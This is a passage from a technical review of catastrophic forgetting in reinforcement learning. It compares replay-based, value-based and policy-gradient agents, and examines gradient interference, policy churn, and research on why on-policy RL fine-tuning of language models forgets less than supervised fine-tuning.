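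An agent can also forget while its buffer still contains all its past experience. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four grid-world tasks with a buffer that never discarded anything. In all three runs, the agent kept three of the skills but did badly on the second task, with final scores of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25. Its world model still predicted that task's rewards as well as it did right after training on the task.

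Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the policy, using simulated experience from the forgotten task. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to restore the skill reliably in any of the three runs. Imitating the best quarter of the agent's own simulated attempts restored it in all three, without new steps in the real environment. The agent was small and the tasks were simple, but the result may help explain why Drama forgot so quickly in the parking study. Nolle and colleagues likewise suggest that a world model may apply to every task while the policy trained inside it remains specific to one task.

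### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Whether SAC resisted forgetting in the parking study depends partly on whether the replay buffer counts as part of the agent. For an operator, who cares whether the car can still park, the buffer is as much a part of the system as the weights, and by that standard SAC did better than PPO. But SAC needed a million stored steps to do so, and Pan and colleagues note that stored experience takes up memory and raises privacy concerns.

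It seems more accurate to say that SAC kept training on the old task. A stricter test of retention begins when the last old example leaves the buffer, at step 1.5 million for perpendicular parking, and SAC's performance had started to decline before then. Nolle and colleagues say that replay only delayed and slowed forgetting. Their result doesn't contradict *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which credits on-policy data with reducing forgetting in language models, because that paper compares against supervised fine-tuning, not against an agent that stores examples from old tasks.

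One fair way to compare the agents would be to empty every buffer at each task switch, as Continual World does. This tests the learning rule without help from old data, though researchers have to know when the task changes. Emptying the buffer can also slow new learning, because SAC has to fill it again.

Another approach is to give every agent the same amount of storage. Alyahya and colleagues allowed ARROW, DreamerV3 and a version of SAC about 524,000 observations each. ARROW and DreamerV3 had the same architecture, so ARROW's lower forgetting probably came from which observations it kept, not how many. SAC never became competent at the Atari games with this budget, so its low forgetting is not good evidence that it retains skills. The researchers left out CLEAR because its smallest tested buffer was about ten times as large as the budget. A single budget can favour some methods, so it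 would be better to test several budgets. The budget should also include everything else that a method stores, such as CLEAR's old outputs or EWC's old weights and importance values.

Changing the buffer can also affect how well an agent learns in the first place. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) tested SAC on a simulated walking robot whose floor alternated between high and low friction every 2 million steps. The buffers held from one to one million steps, with 60 runs for each size. Performance didn't rise or fall steadily with buffer size, and no version of SAC recovered from the friction changes as well as Stream-AC, an agent that learns from each step as it arrives without storing it. Even the largest buffer held half of one friction period, so the experiment tested adaptation more than memory.

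For the parking tasks, the missing experiment would train SAC and a policy-gradient agent that uses CLEAR's corrections, once with buffers emptied at each task switch and once with the same million stored steps. If the two agents started from similar success rates and forgot equally fast with emptied buffers, storage would probably explain the original gap between PPO and SAC. If SAC still forgot more slowly, something else about its learning rule would have to explain the difference.

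## How one update affects other states in supervised, value-based and policy-gradient learning

Pairwise interference measures how much an update on one example changes the error on another. The gradients at the two examples give an approximate value for this change before the update is made. They also help explain why similar updates can have different effects in supervised learning, value-based agents such as DQN, and policy-gradient agents.

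### Gradient inner products

Suppose a network with weights θ takes a small gradient step to reduce its loss J on an example b:

θ′ = θ − α ∇J(b)

To first order, the loss on another example a changes by its own gradient times the change in the weights:

change in J(a) ≈ ∇J(a) · (θ′ − θ) = −α ∇J(a) · ∇J(b)

The update on b reduces the loss on a if the inner product ∇J(a) · ∇J(b) is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) defines interference as this inner product, so a positive value is helpful. Pairwise interference has the opposite sign.

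The loss depends on the weights only through the network's output f, so the inner product splits into three factors:

∇J(a) · ∇J(b) = J′(a) × J′(b) × [∇f(a) · ∇f(b)]

J′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. For half the squared error, it has the same size as the error. The term in brackets is the function interference, which measures how much a change in the output for b changes the output for a. The whole product is the loss interference, which is negative if the outputs for a and b usually rise together but one is too high and the other too low.

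In reinforcement learning, the loss changes as the policy and the targets change, so loss interference can shift even if the network responds to its inputs exactly as before. Bengio and colleagues found that function interference was more stable during training, so they mainly used that measure.

### The same update with fixed and moving targets

Suppose the corridor agent estimates values with the linear function V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ instead of a table. Square A has the features (1, 0) and square B has (0.8, 0.6). It currently estimates 7.1 for A and 9 for B, while the correct values are 9 and 10. The agent steps forward from B and receives the reward of 10, so the error at B is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the update adds 0.1 × 1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.08, 0.06) to the weights. V(B) rises by 0.1, and V(A) rises by 0.08 even though the agent did not visit A.

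In supervised regression, A would have a fixed label. If that label were 8.1, the error at A would fall from 1 to 0.92. Half the squared error would fall by 0.077, close to the 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.08 predicted from the gradients.

In temporal-difference learning, the target for A is 0.9 × V(B), so the same update also raises the target, from 8.1 to 8.19. The target rises more than the estimate, so the error at A grows from 1 to 1.01.

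Although this error is larger, the agent's estimate for A has moved from 7.1 to 7.18, closer to the correct value of 9. The temporal-difference loss is therefore an unreliable sign of lost knowledge when the targets move. The function interference between A and B is 0.8 throughout.

Moving targets can also make learning diverge. If B's features were (2, 0), an update that raised V(A) by 0.1 would raise V(B) by 0.2 and the target for A by 0.18. Repeated updates at A would then raise both V(A) and its target, widening the gap between them each time, unless updates at B corrected the error. A target network delays this by keeping the target fixed until the network is next refreshed. Liu, White and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* that how often the target network was refreshed had a dominant effect on interference.

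A policy-gradient update from one state also changes how the agent acts in others. Suppose the agent steps forward with probability 1/(1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)), both weights start at 0, and a forward step from B is 1 point better than the baseline. The REINFORCE update adds 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.04, 0.03) to the weights, which raises the probability of stepping forward in A from 0.50 to 0.51. The update doesn't alter returns already recorded, but it changes how the agent will act in B and therefore the returns that will follow A in later episodes.

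### Classifiers and agents trained on the same images

Bengio and colleagues compared interference in supervised and reinforcement learning using photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset and small photographs of objects and animals from CIFAR-10. The supervised classifiers saw each whole image. The reinforcement learning agents began with only an 8 × 8-pixel window in the middle, and at each step they could move the window to reveal more of the image or guess one of the ten classes. An episode ended with a correct guess or after 20 steps. Some agents learned with Double DQN, a variant of DQN, and others with REINFORCE.

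Each image was a separate environment, so the researchers could test the agents on new images, just as they tested the classifiers. They varied the width and depth of the networks and the number of training images, from 20 to 50,000, and ran each combination at least three times. They also trained networks on two regression datasets. For every network, they compared function interference with the generalisation gap, which is how much worse the network did on new examples than on its training examples.

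| Learner | Correlation for a fixed amount of data | Correlation across all amounts of data |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Positive | Above 0.9 |
| Regression | Positive for some amounts | Weakly negative |
| Double DQN | Strongly negative with enough data | Weakly negative |
| REINFORCE | Mostly weak | Positive, but lower than for classifiers |

Bengio and colleagues found that low interference tended to accompany good generalisation in classifiers but poor generalisation in Double DQN agents. They conclude that value-based agents with low interference often memorise their training data.

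The middle column is the better evidence, because the amount of training data almost entirely determined the generalisation gap. A correlation across all amounts could arise simply because more data changed both the gap and the interference. Even the middle column has a weakness, because for networks with several outputs the researchers measured only the largest, which is the confidence in the top class for a classifier and the highest Q-value for a Double DQN agent. Unlike Q-values, confidence cannot exceed 100%, and it hardly changes with the weights when it is close to that limit. With two classes, it changes about 25 times less at 99% than at 50%. A classifier can therefore have low interference because it is confident, even if it uses the same features for many images.

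### Neighbouring states in Atari games

Bengio and colleagues next tested how an update on one state in an Atari game affected nearby states. They recorded play by a trained Rainbow agent in Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix and Seaquest, then trained new networks on these recordings. For each update, they measured the change in temporal-difference loss for states up to 30 steps before or after the one used in the update.

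When networks learned from fixed targets (the returns in the recordings, the trained agent's Q-values, or one-step targets calculated from those Q-values), an update generally helped other states within about ten steps. With ordinary Q-learning, in which a network builds targets from its own estimates, the benefit was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance. With plain SGD or RMSProp, Q-learning's effect was slightly negative. Q-learning's targets had the same form as the fixed one-step targets, so its weaker effect probably came from the network's use of its own changing estimates.

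TD(λ) provides a more direct test of this explanation. It averages targets that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, and λ sets how much weight the longer ones receive. With λ = 0, the target depends on the estimate for the next state. With λ = 0.9, this one-step target has a weight of 10%, and as λ approaches 1 the target approaches the full return. On Ms. Pac-Man, a higher λ made the gradients at neighbouring states more alike, and an update at one state helped its neighbours more.

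The targets in this test came from a frozen copy of the network, refreshed every 10,000 steps, so an update couldn't move them as it moves the target for A in the corridor. A more likely cause is that one-step targets are inconsistent between neighbouring states, whereas longer returns from those states include mostly the same future rewards.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this inconsistency with two sequences of value estimates in a game without rewards or discounting, where the target for each estimate is the next estimate in the sequence. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the estimates are below their targets, so an update that raises one estimate and its neighbours moves them all in the right direction. In the sequence 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors alternate in sign, so the same update moves half of the estimates in the wrong direction. In networks trained on Ms. Pac-Man, function interference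 was correlated with how often the errors changed sign (0.71), and networks with high levels of both scored much worse. A very small learning rate reduced the problem but required many more updates.

### Value networks that update like a lookup table

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* how temporal-difference learning could reduce interference. Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two squares without reward, the discount is 0.9, and a table stores its value estimates. If both estimates are too high by 1, each target is too high by 0.9, so the temporal-difference error is only 0.1 in size. If one estimate is too high by 1 and the other too low by 1, the temporal-difference errors are 1.9 in size. With a step size of 0.1, updating both squares once removes 1% of an error the estimates share but 19% of an error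 in the difference between them. Learning from full returns would remove 10% of either.

Temporal-difference learning therefore finds sharp differences between successive states before it finds the overall level of the values. Lyle and colleagues argue that when a network is trained on such targets early in learning, it develops features that separate the states, and that these features limit the spread of later updates.

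To test this, they made a trial update on each of a set of stored transitions, starting from the same weights each time, and recorded in a matrix how each update changed the values of all the sampled states. In a lookup table, each update changes only its own entry, so the matrix has full rank. If the value function has a single weight, every update changes the states' values in the same proportions, and the rank is 1. Their "update rank" counts the independent patterns of change in the matrix, leaving out any whose strength (singular value) is less than a tenth of the largest.

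In Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank of DQN agents started low, rose substantially within 5 million frames, and ended higher than that of a network with random weights. Agents trained without reward kept a low update rank. Their targets contained no sharp differences to learn, so this result supports the explanation that learning such differences raises the rank.

For policy gradients, Lyle and colleagues compared PPO, whose policy (the actor) and value estimates (the critic) share layers, with DAAC, which gives the actor and critic separate networks. They trained both on Procgen, using ten levels per game and four seeds. Early in training, DAAC's critic had the highest update rank and the actors had the lowest, so an update for one state tended to change an actor's behaviour in many other states. Later in training, the actors had higher update rank than the critic in some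 games.

Update rank also doesn't measure how strong the interference is. With equal errors at A and B in the corridor example, the matrix has rows (0.1, 0.08) and (0.08, 0.1), and its two patterns have strengths of 0.18 and 0.02. The weaker pattern is just above the cut-off, so the update rank is 2, the same as for a lookup table, even though 80% of each change carries over to the other square.

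Low interference can make learning more stable. Lyle and colleagues simulated a circle of 50 states with a reward at one of them, and trained value estimates on only 40 states. When updates spread widely and the discount factor was 0.99, temporal-difference learning diverged, but learning from full returns did not. When updates spread very little, the estimates fitted the training states well but stayed at zero for the other ten states.

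On Procgen, training new networks to imitate finished PPO agents recovered some of the lost generalisation, and the new networks did clearly better than the originals on new levels of five games. This is consistent with early targets having damaged the original networks, but imitation also has fixed targets and stable data, so the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

### Policies that change outside the training batch

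An update to DQN can change its preferred action in many states even if, much as in a lookup table, the update barely affects the values of other states. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that a single update to a Double DQN agent changed the preferred action in about 9% of the states sampled from its replay buffer. When they asked more than 50 researchers and engineers how many updates a change of 10% would take, the median guess was 1,000.

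Small differences between action values help to explain this churn. If the agent values left at 5.01 and right at 5.00, a change of 0.02 in either value can reverse its choice. Training that widened these differences reduced the churn. Replacing the moving targets with recorded returns did not reduce it, so bootstrapping is not the main cause of the churn.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, connect churn to gradient inner products. To first order, the change in a Q-value outside the training batch is the step size times the error in the batch times the function interference (the gradient inner product). They found churn in PPO as well as in three value-based or actor-critic methods. PPO's clipping limits policy changes only for states in the current batch, so an update can change the policy by more than the limit in other states,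 including ones already trained on.

Their remedy, CHAIN, penalises changes in the network's outputs on a separate batch of states. In networks four times the usual width, it raised PPO's return from 3,014 to 4,917 on a simulated four-legged robot and from 2,998 to 4,831 on a humanoid. It also improved most results with the other methods. Each agent trained on only one task, so the gains show that unwanted changes can slow learning, but not how much they contribute to forgetting between tasks.

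In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) give some support to the contrast between actors and critics. They trained PPO on Procgen with separate actor and critic networks and measured how much information each network's features carried about which level the agent was playing. The actor's features carried 20% less of this information than a shared network's, and the critic's carried 35% more. If a critic distinguishes more between levels, an update on one level might affect its values on others less, but the study did not measure interference.

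### Less overwriting and less generalisation

Liu and colleagues show the benefit of low interference in a world with two rooms. The agent has to reach the bottom-right corner of one room and the top-left corner of the other, and its input includes the room's number. A DQN agent that moved from room 1 to room 2 a third of the way through training lost its ability to navigate room 1. A linear agent with separate, fixed features for each room kept that ability. Its function interference between the rooms was zero, so training in one room could neither damage nor improve its performance in the other. The lack of transfer did little harm here because the rooms required opposite behaviour, but it would matter if the rooms were similar.

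These studies don't show that value-based agents forget less than policy-gradient agents, because neither Bengio and colleagues nor Lyle and colleagues trained agents on a sequence of tasks and then retested them on the earlier ones. The update matrices for DQN used states from the agent's replay buffer, so they show how updates spread within the current game but could miss interference with an earlier game whose data have left the buffer. The Memento experiment suggests that interference can hold back value-based agents even within a single game.

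A gradient inner product also applies to only one small step from the current weights, so predicting forgetting would require measuring the inner product repeatedly during training.

### Gradient angles and forgetting in recent studies

The angle between two gradients shows whether they agree in direction, regardless of their size. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) reports a clear relationship between this angle and forgetting in a simple supervised system. As the second task changed gradually from a copy of the first to its exact opposite, with the same inputs throughout, the gradients went from aligned to opposed and forgetting rose from none to its highest level. Between these extremes the angles varied more, partly because one of the gradients could be very small.

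Angles between gradients have been less informative in language models. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed almost perpendicular throughout reinforcement learning on both, yet performance in mathematics later fell. The paper suggests that the gradients conflict only in parts of the network, so an average over all the weights can hide the conflict.

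*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) also found nearly perpendicular gradients, between the reasoning and tool-call parts of an answer. The paper treats this as evidence of competition, because the average of the two gradients is ideal for neither skill. To first order, however, a step along one of two perpendicular gradients doesn't harm the other skill, and a step along their average improves both, each at half the rate of a step along its own gradient.

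A supervised update can interfere with earlier predictions even when every training answer is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows this in a linear model that chooses among several acceptable answers. If the training examples for a new task all use one style, learning that style can also shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. An exact policy gradient that rewards all correct answers equally avoids this problem if the model initially gives them equal probability, but real language models rarely start that way. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but left direct measurement of gradient interference between tasks to future work.

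## Whether on-policy policy gradients protect old skills

Studies of language models often find that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. A common explanation is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so the model has less reason to move far from what it already does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, develop this into an argument with two premises:

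1. A new task usually has many solutions. On-policy training tends to end at one that is close to the starting policy in KL divergence.
2. That divergence, measured on inputs from the new task, predicts how much the model loses on old tasks.

Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when both reach the same performance on the new task. Matching performance is important because a model that has learned little of the new task has usually forgotten little too.

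### One update on an unlikely action

A softmax policy gives each action a a score z(a), called a logit, and chooses the action with probability e^z(a) / Σ e^z(b), where the sum runs over all actions b. A supervised step towards a changes its logit by

α [1 − π(a)]

and the expected policy-gradient step changes it by

α π(a) [R(a) − R̄]

where R(a) is the reward for the action and R̄ is the policy's average reward. Suppose α is 1, the right action has probability 0.01 and earns a reward of 1, and all other actions earn nothing. The supervised step raises the right action's logit by 0.99. The average reward is 0.01, so the policy-gradient step raises it by 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

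The second figure is an average over attempts. Without a baseline, the agent learns only from the one attempt in 100 that picks the right action, and then it takes the full step of 0.99.

If there is only one wrong action, the supervised step raises the probability of the right one from 0.01 to 0.068, and the policy-gradient step raises it to 0.0102. The KL divergences from the old policy to the new ones are about 0.041 and 0.000002. This gap does not strongly support the first premise, because the two new policies have different success rates. With only two actions, any two policies with the same success rate are identical, so if the policy-gradient agent kept training until it caught up, it would have moved exactly as far as the supervised one, only more slowly.

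### When a task has several right answers

The methods can end in different places if there is more than one right answer. Suppose a model gives two right answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and a wrong one with probability 0.5. The policy (0.8, 0.2, 0) is always right and still prefers the first answer to the second by four to one. Its divergence from the starting policy π₀ is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.69

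If a supervised dataset contained only the second answer, training would move the policy towards (0, 1, 0). This policy is also always right, but its divergence is ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling from the starting policy and discarding the wrong answers gives the always-right policy closest to the starting one, which is (0.8, 0.2, 0) in the example. They treat policy-gradient training as repeating this procedure, with the model sampling answers, keeping the right ones and fitting itself to them. Under certain conditions, the repeated procedure converges to the always-right policy closest to the starting one that the model can represent.

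The proof makes fairly strong assumptions. Each round of fitting must be exact or become nearly so, and the policies must belong to an exponential family, which neural networks in general do not. A plain policy-gradient step also doesn't preserve the four-to-one preference. In the example, the average reward is 0.5, so the step raises the logits of the two right answers by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the preference grows to about 4.6 to one. Moving towards the answer it already favoured keeps the policy much closer to its starting point than training on the supervised dataset would, but not as close as possible.

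In the linear model of *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, supervised training forgets more because it learns the teacher's preferred style among right answers. In simulations that averaged out sampling noise, the gap disappeared when the teacher had no preferred style, which supports the idea that this preference causes the extra forgetting. The gap is also temporary in this model because all the tasks share the same rule for right and wrong. If supervised training continues with small enough steps, errors on old and new tasks eventually return to zero.

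### The experiments in *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They also fine-tuned a robot-control model. They used the same prompts for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning used a reward for success and no KL penalty, while the supervised models learned from given answers, which came from DeepSeek R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry. The researchers measured forgetting in the language models with six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, factual knowledge and programming.

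They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach, so the comparison does hold new-task performance roughly equal. Scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as models learned the new task with reinforcement learning, but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The drop was sharpest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses. Supervised models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off on the chemistry task as the 3-billion-parameter model.

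To test the second premise, the researchers needed hundreds of complete training runs, so they built a small image task called ParityMNIST. The network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on this task together with Fashion MNIST, using 500 images from each, and then on parity alone. One supervised dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer of the right parity.

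The two supervised datasets and reinforcement learning produced different trade-offs, but when the researchers plotted forgetting on Fashion MNIST against KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the parity images, all the results fell on one curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models, R² was 0.71. The table compares several measures of change on the small task.

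| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π ‖ π₀) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Change in hidden activations (two measures) | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34–0.58 |

The best predictor of forgetting is KL(π₀ ‖ π), whereas the proof concerns KL(π ‖ π₀). Two facts make this mismatch less serious. For any given success rate, the same policy minimises both divergences, and it keeps the starting policy's relative preferences among the right answers and among the wrong ones. The two divergences also predicted forgetting almost equally well.

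In the most convincing test, the researchers made ideal labels by taking the starting network's probabilities for digits of the right parity on each image, rescaling them to add up to 1, and sampling a label from the result. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network that had already finished reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. On this task, then, the extra forgetting in supervised learning depended on which correct labels the network had to learn, not on the learning rule.

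Another proposed explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage was that it changes only a small share of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this pattern to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds away very small changes. When they used 32-bit numbers, performance was identical, but the updates were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

### Negative examples and on-policy data

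Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in at least two ways. It trains on the model's own answers, and it usually makes wrong answers less likely as well as making right ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these differences by training on the chemistry task with four objectives.

| | Model's current answers | Answers from a fixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
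| Right and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |
| Right answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | Supervised fine-tuning |

SimPO trains a model to prefer a right answer to a wrong one, and here the wrong answers came from another model. 1–0 Reinforce ignores wrong answers and makes a supervised update on right ones. 1–0 Reinforce had about the same trade-off as GRPO, while SimPO resembled supervised fine-tuning. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, also reached a given accuracy while diverging less from the starting model. Negative examples therefore seem neither necessary nor sufficient for good retention, though this test covered only one task.

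The result is relevant to *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, which explains the gap differently. Shenfeld and colleagues describe its explanation as learning from negative examples, while *Retaining by Doing* describes it as regularisation by a particular advantage estimator, a formula for how much better an answer is than the model's average.

*Retaining by Doing* tests the second version by comparing GRPO with REINFORCE, which has no such estimator. With rewards of 0 and 1, REINFORCE also gets no reward signal from wrong answers, so the comparison is relevant to both versions. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Each cell shows the gain on the new task, followed by the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points.

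| New task | Supervised fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

On general knowledge and arithmetic, GRPO learned more than supervised fine-tuning and forgot nothing measurable, so a lack of learning can't explain its better retention. The evidence from REINFORCE is weaker because it gained only 7.5 points on arithmetic, and on instructions it forgot about twice as much as GRPO for a similar gain. The estimator may therefore contribute to retention, even if it isn't the main cause.

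The researchers also removed GRPO's KL penalty. The trade-off stayed about the same for every model and task except Llama models trained to follow instructions. This agrees with *RL's Razor*, whose language-model and robot experiments used no penalty.

### How fresh the answers must be

A model's own answers go out of date as it learns. *Retaining by Doing* compares several ways of generating them for supervised training. When the starting model wrote all the answers in advance and the researchers kept only the correct ones, forgetting was still severe. When the model wrote a new set at the start of each pass through the data, its accuracy roughly matched or exceeded that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with little or no forgetting. Supervised training on answers saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. The data therefore don't have to be perfectly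 on-policy to limit forgetting, which helps because generating new answers at every step takes a lot of compute.

The failure of the first method fits poorly with the theory in *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling correct answers from the starting model gives the distribution of correct answers closest to that model, and they based their ideal labels on the same principle. Yet a Llama model with 1 billion parameters lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, more than the 28.9 points it lost after training on a larger model's answers.

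A likely reason is that the model fitted the particular samples it saw instead of the distribution they came from. It trained twice on at most five answers to each question. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO, so it had moved away from the starting model even though its training data had stayed close. A smaller learning rate reduced forgetting but kept the model from reaching the same accuracy, even with ten passes over the data. The first premise therefore depends on how training proceeds as well as on which solution is closest.

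Training on fresh answers does not always protect old skills either. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, studied self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), in which a model writes an answer and a second copy of the model, given extra information such as a correct solution, acts as the teacher. The model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every token (a word or part of a word). The data are on-policy, but the targets come from the teacher instead of a single reward for the whole answer.

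They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the first stage, SDPO with a fixed teacher scored 56.4% on a mathematics test, compared with 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% for the original model. By the end of the sequence, the SDPO model had fallen to 34.4% on mathematics. It scored 9.9% on tool use, compared with 48.9% for the original model. GRPO finished above the original model in every category. A version of SDPO whose teacher followed the changing model fell almost to zero after the third stage.

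Wang and colleagues attribute this to the teacher favoring one way of reaching the answer over others that would succeed equally often. They prove that learning the teacher's choices moves the model at least as far from its starting policy as its success rate requires, and usually further. This weakens the claim that on-policy data are enough to prevent forgetting, but it fits the broader idea that unnecessary movement causes forgetting. SDPO also learned more than GRPO in the early stages, so it had more skill to forget.

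### Forward and reverse KL

*Retaining by Doing* has its own theoretical account, based on the direction of the KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence KL(π* ‖ π), where π* is the distribution of the training answers. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β minimises the reverse divergence KL(π ‖ π*), where the target is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y. In the example with three answers, a penalty strength of 0.05 multiplies the odds of each right answer against the wrong one by e^20, or about 485 million. The target is therefore almost exactly (0.8, 0.2, 0), the closest policy that is always right.

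The forward divergence heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to outputs that are common under the target distribution, whereas the reverse divergence allows it to concentrate on one part of the target and give little probability to the rest. This suggests that supervised learning, which minimises the forward divergence, should forget less, but the experiments found the opposite.

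A simulation reproduced both outcomes. The target distribution had two bell-shaped peaks, a large one at −3 for old knowledge and a small one at 3.5 for the new task. The researchers measured how much the learner's distribution overlapped with each peak, and stopped training once the overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9. The supervised learner trained on samples from the new peak, while the reinforcement learner trained on its own samples.

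When the learner had a single peak, that peak had to move away from the old position to reach the new one. Supervised training forgot less in this case, reducing overlap with the old peak by 0.64, compared with 0.70 for reinforcement learning. When the learner started with two peaks, one near the old knowledge and a spare one at 0.5, reinforcement learning forgot less. It moved the spare peak into place and left the other largely intact, while supervised training reduced overlap with the old peak by 0.12.

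This protection depended on how far the spare peak had to move. The distance was 3 units in the main simulation, and when the researchers increased it to between 4 and 6, reinforcement learning began to forget as well. A large pretrained model may often have some ability close to what a new task requires, but an agent that learns from scratch may not. This could help explain why PPO lost nearly all its earlier skills in the parking study, even though its data were also on-policy.

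Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse the two-peak case mathematically. If the peaks don't overlap and the learner already has the right shape for each, the supervised loss on new data alone is

ln [1 / (1 − w)]

where w is the share of probability on the old peak. This loss is 1.39 when w is 0.75, 0.69 when w is 0.5 and zero only when w is zero, so training removes the old peak entirely. The reverse divergence from a target that gives the old peak a share v is

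w ln(w/v) + (1 − w) ln[(1 − w)/(1 − v)]

This is lowest when w equals v, so the learner keeps the old peak.

However, the reinforcement learning target already includes the old behaviour, while the supervised data contain only the new behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that if a fraction of the supervised data came from the old peak, the supervised learner would keep exactly that fraction of its probability there. The proof therefore depends at least as much on what the target contains as on the direction of the divergence.

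It is also unclear how well the two-peak model describes a language model. In the simulation, old and new behaviour compete for the same probability, but a language model has a separate distribution for each prompt, so learning new answers to chemistry questions does not directly take probability away from the answers to coding questions. Any damage has to spread through the shared weights, which the simulation leaves out. The target in the formula above also exists only with a KL penalty, yet GRPO usually retained old skills about as well without one.

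### Whether new-task divergence predicts forgetting

The second premise has had mixed results outside the experiments in *RL's Razor*. Across two small models, three tasks and three training methods, *Retaining by Doing* reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. The figures for two of the tasks show where the relationship holds and where it fails. Each cell gives the divergence followed by the drop in percentage points.

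| Model and new task | Own saved answers | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |

GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every row, and also on the arithmetic puzzles. Of the two supervised methods, however, the one with the smaller divergence forgot more in four of the six cases across all three tasks and both models.

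Raw KL values are even less reliable for comparisons between tasks, so they are not a safe guide to how much forgetting to expect on an unfamiliar one. Training the Llama model on arithmetic with GRPO produced a KL divergence of 70.6 without any drop, while training the Qwen model on its own general-knowledge answers produced a divergence of only 3.0 and a 14-point drop. The divergences are probably summed over whole answers, so tasks with longer answers would have larger ones.

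Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, looked for the same relationship in models that learned new facts from two collections of documents, one of invented news stories and one of biomedical texts. They compared the divergence per token on the training documents with forgetting in two skills.

| Model | Training documents | Correlation, following instructions | Correlation, mathematics |
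|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

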